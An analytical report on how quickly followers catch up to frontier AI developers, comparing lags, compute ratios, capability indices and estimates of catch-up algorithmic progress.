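# Catch-up in AI races: how the pace of the frontier changes the cost and speed of following

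## Leaders, followers and the distance between them

The leader in AI is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, and the frontier is the level of capability that model has reached. Followers are developers behind the leader that are trying to catch up. So far, they have reached most frontier capabilities within months, often with a small fraction of the computing power the leader used. How long a lead lasts and what it takes to catch up affect competition between AI companies and between the United States and China. They also affect whether a leader could slow down for safety without losing its place.

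OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers), on 5 December 2024, after a weaker preview version in September. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model on 28 May 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, scores o1 at 142.8 and the updated R1 at 142.2 on its scale of general capability, a difference far inside the error margins of both scores. Epoch estimates that R1 took much less computation to train, at 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For o1, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives only a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. Epoch has a firmer estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 142.0. That model took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch's estimate, about eight times as many as R1.

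DeepSeek reached o1's level nearly six months after OpenAI, using perhaps a tenth of the computation. By then OpenAI had released o3, which came out in April 2025 and scores 147.3.

A faster frontier can leave followers further behind or help them advance. A faster leader covers more ground each month, and each new step may require more computing power than a follower has. But every release also gives followers a target they know is reachable, hints about the method, and a stronger model to learn from. Both effects can operate at once, and a follower can gain on one measure of distance while losing on another.

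### Compute, capability and the pace of the frontier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on a pair of numbers. Published estimates usually cover the final training run but not the experiments before it. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, at followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI as well as at leaders.

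As methods improve, developers get better results from the same number of operations. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), accounted for this with effective compute, the amount of compute that a developer using the methods of an earlier base year would have needed for the same result. If a run today uses 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a result that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the base year's methods, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute is hard to estimate because nobody trained the old-style model at the larger size. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models, and the answer may depend on scale, because some innovations, including the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), save proportionally more compute in larger runs.

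Capability is harder to count. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, is informative only for a while: early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale with a technique from educational testing called item response theory. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the fit. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty b and a slope s, and the expected score is

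score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how steeply scores rise with capability around that point. A single statistical fit then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed scores. Two models can therefore be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units have no natural meaning, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

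Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on this index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That implies roughly 8 points a year in the earlier period (own arithmetic; the label marks figures that come from no source). Individual scores are consistent with the later rate. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, a gain of about 15.5 points a year (own arithmetic). The faster pace has held since then, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5 after thirteen months. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate explanation for the change. scaling01 dates a break in the trend to their arrival in the third quarter of 2024, and sees a second, more debatable break in November 2025, when models that carry out long tasks on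 their own took off.

Better methods produce two kinds of progress that discussions of "algorithmic progress" often conflate. Catch-up progress lowers the compute needed for a capability that some developer has already reached. R1's saving over o1 is an example. The catch-up rate is the factor by which that compute requirement falls in a year, and anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure it. Frontier algorithmic progress raises the best capability attainable with a fixed amount of compute, as o1 did. If Epoch's assumptions are right, OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with relatively little additional training compute, yet o1 scored 142.8, compared with 129.4 for GPT-4o in November 2024. That gain is most of a year's advance at the recent pace, though o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

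The two rates can differ. A follower can save by using things that exist only once a leader has reached the same level, such as the leader's published results or its model's outputs, but these don't help the leader advance further. A high catch-up rate is therefore poor evidence that the frontier would keep advancing quickly on fixed compute.

### Four ways to measure the distance

The compute ratio, D, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and it depends heavily on whose compute one counts. Between o1 and R1 it was about 10. Between companies, Epoch reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Between countries, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. The ratio can mislead even for single models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 137.7 and took an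 estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a DeepSeek-V3 update from the following month scores 137.2 and took 3.3 × 10²⁴, which makes D about 115 (own arithmetic). Much of that ratio probably comes from GPT-4.5's low score for its size (o1 had already scored five points higher), and only part from any skill on DeepSeek's side.

The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower in points on a capability measure. The lag is the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. When both sides move steadily, two formulas tie these together (own arithmetic):

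capability gap = leader's pace × lag

catch-up time = capability gap ÷ follower's pace

The second formula uses the follower's pace after the leader stops, which nobody has observed. A follower that is fast partly because it copies the leader would presumably slow down once it had nothing new to copy.

The measures can give quite different results. Suppose the leader gains 8 points a year up to some date, and that in the next year the leader gains 16 points and the follower gains 14.

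| | At the first date | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 120 | 136 |
| Follower's score | 114 | 128 |
| Capability gap | 6 points | 8 points |
| Lag | 9 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time at 14 points a year | about 5 months | about 7 months |

All of these numbers are my own arithmetic. Measured by lag, the follower is closing in, since the lag has shrunk by a third, from nine months to six. But the capability gap has grown by a third, because the leader is now moving faster and makes more progress in six months than it used to make in nine. The time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stood still has also grown by a third.

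Published figures nearly always give the lag, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap. The same article also gives a "forward-looking gap" of 11 months, from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, to March 2027, when the trend for Chinese models would reach the score of 161 that scaling01 estimates for Mythos. This gap differs from a catch-up time because it starts in the past and uses a trend from years in which American companies kept releasing models. The trend would reach that score less than eight months after the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model at the time (own arithmetic).

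### Measured lags

Most measurements compare either open-weight models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The two comparisons overlap a good deal, since most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, but not completely, because Alibaba, for instance, keeps some of its strongest models closed.

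On the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average from January 2023 to October 2025, or around 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it gives a gap of four months, or 8 points. The one-month difference is weak evidence of a trend, and the point figures are not on the same scale. In 2025 Epoch compared the 7-point gap to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are only 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 table, presumably because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in.

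Evaluators have studied one follower, GLM-5.2, in unusual detail. The Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released it with open weights on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looked up the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks that a private firm maintains. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran models ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fitted its own version of item response theory to its own set of tests in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

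| Evaluator and test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months (own arithmetic) |
| CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months (own arithmetic) |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

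The estimated lag for a single model therefore ranges from 3.4 to 7 months. The longer figures come from broader tests or from longer chains of action. AISI treats its simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a model may stall when it can't sustain a long task, even if it has the cyber skill. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag.

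AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. This narrowing of the gap applies to cyber tasks and may not have lasted. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen, and AISI was careful not to predict that open-weight models would repeat them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a first test of whether they would. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which the best models managed on an average of 20. The two institutes did not convert this capability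 gap into months. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* showed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scoring on Epoch's cyber index where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI and Epoch use different tasks, so the rise from 4–7 to 6–7 months may or may not be real.

Most estimates of the gap between China and the United States across all domains are somewhat longer. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, about 8 months behind, and found that Chinese models have generally trailed by about that much. On the ECI, scaling01 estimates 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 and about 6 months from trend lines. 80,000 Hours estimates 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. Epoch AI gives no figure in its essay but judges that Chinese models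 have not fallen far behind on the ECI. It guesses, with little confidence, that this is because the compute ratio has not changed much. The essay also quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI saying that the gap may be widening.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late 2026, suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies guard their models' outputs better. It bases this partly on Epoch's figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which it presents as a gap in general intelligence, although Epoch measured only cyber skills. The forecast may still prove right, but the cyber figure does not confirm it.

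### Why the figures disagree

The choice of benchmarks accounts for most of the distortion in estimates of how far followers trail leaders. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models two months old. On CAISI's tests, it looked similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes from how well each test separates the models. V4 Pro got 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems where GPT-5.5 got 100%, and scores that high leave little room to tell models apart. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them afterwards to make V4 Pro look worse.

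Two respectable indices can give very different lags for the same model. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 trails by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and followers can see those tests and train hard for them. A comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found nearly the same trend on public and private benchmarks but a gap almost twice as large on the private ones. Private tests may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms, which may serve the models badly. Still, when a lag is measured only on public tests, it is safer to assume that the true lag is longer.

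Lags are also hard to measure because models arrive in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI, and no closed model has exactly that score. Its lag is 6.4 months if measured from GPT-5 Pro (150.2, October 2025) and 5.1 months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025) (own arithmetic). The score itself is uncertain too, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range would put K2.6 level with the best closed models of the day. Capability gaps also jump: K2.6 was 6 points behind the best closed model on its release day and nearly 8 points behind three days later, when GPT-5.5 Pro appeared. Fitting smooth trend lines avoids these jumps but hides real breaks in the trend. Most single-model lags are also biased downward, because evaluators measure them on the follower's release date, when the follower is at its closest. The lag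 then grows by a day every day until the follower's next release.

Unreleased models are the hardest to correct for, because a lag measured from release dates misses models that a leader keeps in-house. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026, and adds perhaps a month to the lag for their longer safety testing. Followers may have unreleased models too, which would narrow the gap. Still, when the public lag is five months, the leader's best internal model could be considerably further ahead.

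Even with errors of this size, comparing the lags with the pace of the frontier partly answers the opening question. If followers had stayed at 8 points a year after the leaders went to 15, their lag would have grown by more than five months every year (own arithmetic). Instead, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the distance between open and closed models had narrowed over the previous two years, to between four and eight months. Followers must have sped up along with the leaders, and scaling01's fitted rates support this, with Moonshot gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, against 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic without Mythos. But the same lag in months is now a larger gap in points. Six months equalled about 4 points at the old pace and equals about 7.5 at the new one (own arithmetic). The lags cannot show whether the leaders' progress sped up the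 followers or whether both drew on the same growth in chips and the same published research.

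## At the frontier, each step of capability multiplies the cost

The leader depends heavily on that growth in chips. At the frontier, each equal gain in capability has required multiplying compute by the same factor. If a developer moves up one level by going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the next step of the same size takes it to 10²⁶, which adds ten times as many operations as the first step did. Better methods reduce the compute needed, so no leader has had to increase it by the full multiple. Researchers disagree about how much of the frontier's advance came from compute and how much from methods.

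### The log-linear relation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the statistical method behind the ECI and used it to relate capability to compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k determines how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The term b is software quality, meaning everything apart from the amount of compute: the algorithms, the training data and the developer's skill in combining them. With a higher b, the same compute yields more capability. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, multiplying compute by ten always adds k × ln 10, or about 2.3k, to capability.

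Estimating k is hard because compute and software quality have risen together, so fitting a line through all models would overstate the effect of compute by including gains that came from better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and they used the average, 0.168.

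Much depends on this number, but it rests on only twelve models from one company, none of them reasoning models. Each line is fitted to just four points, so one odd score can change the slope considerably. LLaMA 3.1 has by far the lowest slope, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it but had no strong reason to exclude it. Adding a family of Alibaba's Qwen models barely changes the average (0.1625). Fitting all models at once gives 0.22, which is probably too high because it includes the effect of better methods.

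On that paper's scale, which the ECI rescales, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, which is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, about eight months of frontier progress, or roughly 9 points on the ECI (own arithmetic). The table repeats the calculation for other values of k. Its last column gives the factor by which a leader would have to multiply its compute to make a year's progress without better methods.

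| Basis for k | k | Gain from ten times the compute | The same gain in months of frontier progress | Compute multiple for one year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 units | 6 | 98 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.39 units | 8 | 26 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 units | 10 | 16 |
| All models at once | 0.22 | 0.51 units | 11 | 12 |

The last three columns are this report's own arithmetic. The gain from a tenfold increase varies by a factor of less than two, but the multiple for a year's progress varies by a factor of eight because k appears in an exponent.

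Better software has let leaders advance without multiplying their compute by 26 every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that software alone added about 0.3 units a year at the frontier (range 0.1 to 0.5). The remaining 0.25 units would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year (own arithmetic), which is close to the historical rate of 4.1-fold that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses for frontier models. By this estimate, compute supplied a little under half of the frontier's progress.

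If methods don't improve, doubling the frontier's pace squares the factor by which compute must grow each year. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. With unchanged methods, compute would have to grow about 8-fold each year at the slower pace and about 60-fold at the faster one (own arithmetic). A leader can therefore sustain such an acceleration only if its methods also improve faster.

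### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training data, and fitted this regression:

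log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is whatever lets one company get more out of the same compute than small developers do. The residual covers anything specific to a single model. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 50% would rise to 69%, and one that scores 85% would rise to 93% (own arithmetic).

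Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but it explains 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model of the earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the latest. Mertens and colleagues summarise the share at the frontier as 80 to 90%, and find that better methods matter much more below it. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. By their estimates, the extra compute added 2.9, which is more than the whole gain. Shared methods added 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

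The 5,000-fold figure looks too high, though. It relies on LifeArchitect.ai's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, and Epoch's estimate is about a tenth of that. With Epoch's number, compute rose about 480-fold, which at the same slope still accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 gain in log-odds (own arithmetic).

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, and compute remained the largest contributor. This check is weaker than it looks because they assign the new top model, DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 19 times Epoch's estimate for a later version of the same model. The gap is probably because their formula counts every parameter, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of them for each word. On Epoch's figure, DeepSeek-V3 took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would explain only 0.5 of a 1.8 gain in log-odds (own arithmetic). DeepSeek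 was a follower, so the comparison is better evidence about catching up with little compute than about the frontier, but it does not support the claim that compute explains nearly everything.

The result also depends on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not count the compute that such models use while answering. When those ten are included, scale explains less of the frontier's progress, although compute is still the largest factor. Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. By that standard, GPT-4.5, the endpoint of the comparison, was never at the frontier. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models had only just taken the lead. Compute was probably the largest single driver of progress among conventional models up to that date, but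 for the frontier since then, 80 to 90% is more likely an upper limit than a central estimate.

### Where the straight line fails

The log-linear formula assumes that a better method raises the line by the same amount everywhere. Methods that save proportionally more in larger runs, as the Transformer seems to, make the line steeper. The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose experiments, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

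If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that yield larger gains as developers scale up. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then gain less than the leader from the same published method. A slowdown in compute growth would also slow software progress.

The evidence for it is mixed. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result is extrapolated to a scale five orders of magnitude larger. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changes in the slope contributed almost nothing. Mertens and colleagues tested whether their own slope had risen over time and found small increases, well within the statistical noise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that causation runs the other way. Developers may have found methods that work best at large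 scale because they were scaling up and looking for them. If so, a developer that could no longer add compute might look for other methods, and its progress would slow less than the experiments suggest.

Reasoning models are a bigger problem for the formula, because F counts only training compute. At the average slope, o1's gain of 0.51 units over GPT-4o would have taken about 21 times the training compute (own arithmetic), far more than OpenAI probably added. The formula counts the whole gain as better software, including the part that comes from using extra compute on each answer. Training compute has also become a poor guide to how models rank. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, and performed about as well. According to the Epoch essay, capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in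 training compute, and developers publish too little about the later stages of training for anyone to work out a trend. The calculations above therefore describe the cost of scaling up a fixed recipe. They leave out what a follower must spend to run a model that matches the leader's, and part of what the leader itself now spends.

Benchmarks with a ceiling distort the slope in the other direction. Among the larger models of major developers, Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller ones. Returns to compute may really fall as models grow, and Ho and colleagues allow that the relation might not be linear. But faulty questions keep even a perfect model below 100%, which makes the strongest models look closer together than they are. Overestimating the largest models' compute, as probably happened with GPT-4.5,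 would also flatten the slope. Combining easy and hard tests, as the ECI does, helps with the ceiling, but few models do well on the newest tests, so the difficulty of those tests is uncertain.

### Whether a small budget catches up depends on the measure

If each step costs a multiple of the last, a leader might seem bound to run into diminishing returns while everyone else catches up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made this argument for "meek" models, which developers train on a small, fixed budget. They measured models by their loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text:

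loss = 1070 × F^(−0.155) + 1.7

F is effective compute, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can go below. In the example, both developers start with a budget of $1,000. The meek developer keeps spending that amount, while the leader increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both gain from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader.

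The gap in loss widens at first and then closes. With these numbers, it peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty (own arithmetic). By the tenth year the leader is outspending the meek developer by more than 300,000 to one, but its loss is so close to the floor that the extra spending barely reduces it further.

Gundlach and colleagues found only mixed support in the data. Among commercial models, the best ones in a fixed price range were closing in on the best overall. When they grouped models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They also doubted that the argument covers models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, since such models are not converging on a fixed body of human text. Even a tiny difference in loss may decide a contest between adversaries.

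Fogelson and colleagues, including all three who wrote the earlier paper, then asked which measures of performance behave like loss. They considered any measure that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. In their model, two developers start with the same effective compute, which then grows exponentially for both but faster for one. If the measure has an upper bound, the performance gap between them always shrinks to zero in the end, because both approach the same limit.

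If the measure has no upper bound, the gap shrinks to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than ln ln F, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof assumes that the measure's rate of growth relative to ln ln F eventually rises steadily or falls steadily.) ln ln F grows very slowly, rising only from 4.01 to 4.17 as compute goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP (own arithmetic). If the measure grows exactly as fast as ln ln F, the gap stays constant. A leader therefore pulls away on most of the unbounded measures in use, but not on every possible one.

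The capability score C rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If two developers have equal software, the gap between their scores is k × ln D, where k is the slope of that relation and D is the ratio of their compute. A developer on a fixed budget therefore falls behind by the same number of points each year if the leader multiplies its compute by the same factor each year. Their scores on any single benchmark can still converge, because a benchmark score is a bounded function of C.

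The length of task a model can finish shows how this happens. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, a drop of less than one percentage point, the model has an even chance of finishing a task about ten times as long, at 693 steps (own arithmetic).

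Fogelson and colleagues applied the idea to the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. They assumed it doubles every seven months for the leader, whose spending triples each year, while a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The figures below are this report's own calculations from their constants.

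| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, leader | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

After ten years the developers are less than 3 points apart on one-hour tasks, but the leader can handle tasks more than 200 times as long. Even on one-hour tasks, where scores are bounded, the gap grows between the second year and the fifth. The gap can therefore widen throughout the period for which most companies and governments plan, even if the developers converge in the long run.

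Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the assumptions are generous to both sides. They assume that spending can triple every year, which requires revenue to keep pace. They also assume that the developer with the fixed budget gets the full benefit of better algorithms, although leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Secrecy would delay convergence on bounded measures but would prevent it only if shared progress stopped altogether.

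The right measure depends on what people want from a model. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours cares about the success rate over that stretch, and will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one. One who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the leading model. In chess, the difference between programs stopped mattering for beating humans long ago, and a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Some dangerous capabilities may work the same way. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a phishing campaign, further improvement may add little to that harm, and developers with small budgets will eventually build such models too.

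Neither kind of measure fits a contest where only rank matters. If a government awards a contract to the highest-scoring model, the leader wins however small its advantage, and keeps winning even as the gap narrows.

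## How fast the cost of an existing capability falls

Once one developer has reached a capability, the compute that others need to reach it falls quickly. A little under six months after o1, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched it with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 125-fold a year (own arithmetic). Estimates from larger sets of models range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. They differ partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for several different quantities.

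### How to measure a catch-up rate

A single pair of models gives a very unreliable estimate of how fast the compute needed for a capability falls. GPT-5, for example, matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. As Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹² a year, or about 244 million. Methods did not improve that fast. More probably, Grok 4 used more compute than it needed to reach its level.

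Researchers get a steadier figure by following one level of capability over a longer period:

1. Fix a level, such as a score of 30 on some index.
2. List the models that scored at least that much in order of release, and keep only those that took less training compute than every model before them.
3. Plot the logarithm of compute for these record-setters against their release dates, and fit a straight line.
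4. Read the yearly factor from the slope. If the line falls by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the catch-up rate is 10^1.2, or about 16.

This method needs no theory of how capability depends on compute, unlike estimates that start from the log-linear relation. It also counts every kind of saving, whether the developer found a better algorithm, bought better data or trained on another model's outputs. This is useful for estimating the cost of following, since a follower can use all of these. But the method needs a release date, a score and a compute estimate for every model, and few models have all three, so many lines are based on only a few points.

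### Sixty times a year, or sixteen

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied the method to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) He took compute estimates from Epoch and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The table gives seven of his twelve lines.

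| Minimum score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |

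Scher combined the lines by giving each level a subjective weight and averaging the slopes. On this average, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 57 a year, which he rounds to 60, and halves every two months. The median of the twelve slopes is a factor of 16 a year, with a halving time of about three months. For the year ahead, he estimates a factor of 20, lower than his weighted mean, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

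Most of the gap between 57 and 16 comes from one row of the table, the level at 45. Without it, the weighted mean drops to about 25 (own arithmetic). The series for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Scher remarks that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. The series also covers only a few months, and converting its saving to a yearly rate means raising it to a power, which magnifies any error.

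As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba, both near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The usual rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after adding a tenth for later training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. It came out about seven and a half months later and outperformed the older model. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold saving should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the high estimate well.

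Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer model of the pair, cost one-eleventh as much to train as the older one but about eleven times as much to run on the Artificial Analysis tests (own arithmetic). It is a reasoning model, and it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that running the tests cost roughly $38 for the new model and $3.40 for the old one, although the price per token varies a lot between hosting firms. Reasoning does not explain the whole saving in training, because the two base models also performed about equally well before any reasoning training.

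### How much a few models matter

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result. Many people in the field believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, which would make the models easy to improve on. Shah proposed one estimate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither case.

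Scher had already recalculated each line with one record-setting model left out at a time, letting other models take its place where they qualified. Llama 3.1 affected only one level, and Grok 3 had more influence there. Without Grok 3, the compute needed at level 45 still fell by three and a half orders of magnitude a year. When Scher removed both models from the whole analysis, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong. He added that the change in the mean was still large for two data points, probably due to Grok 3 alone, and that he trusted the median more.

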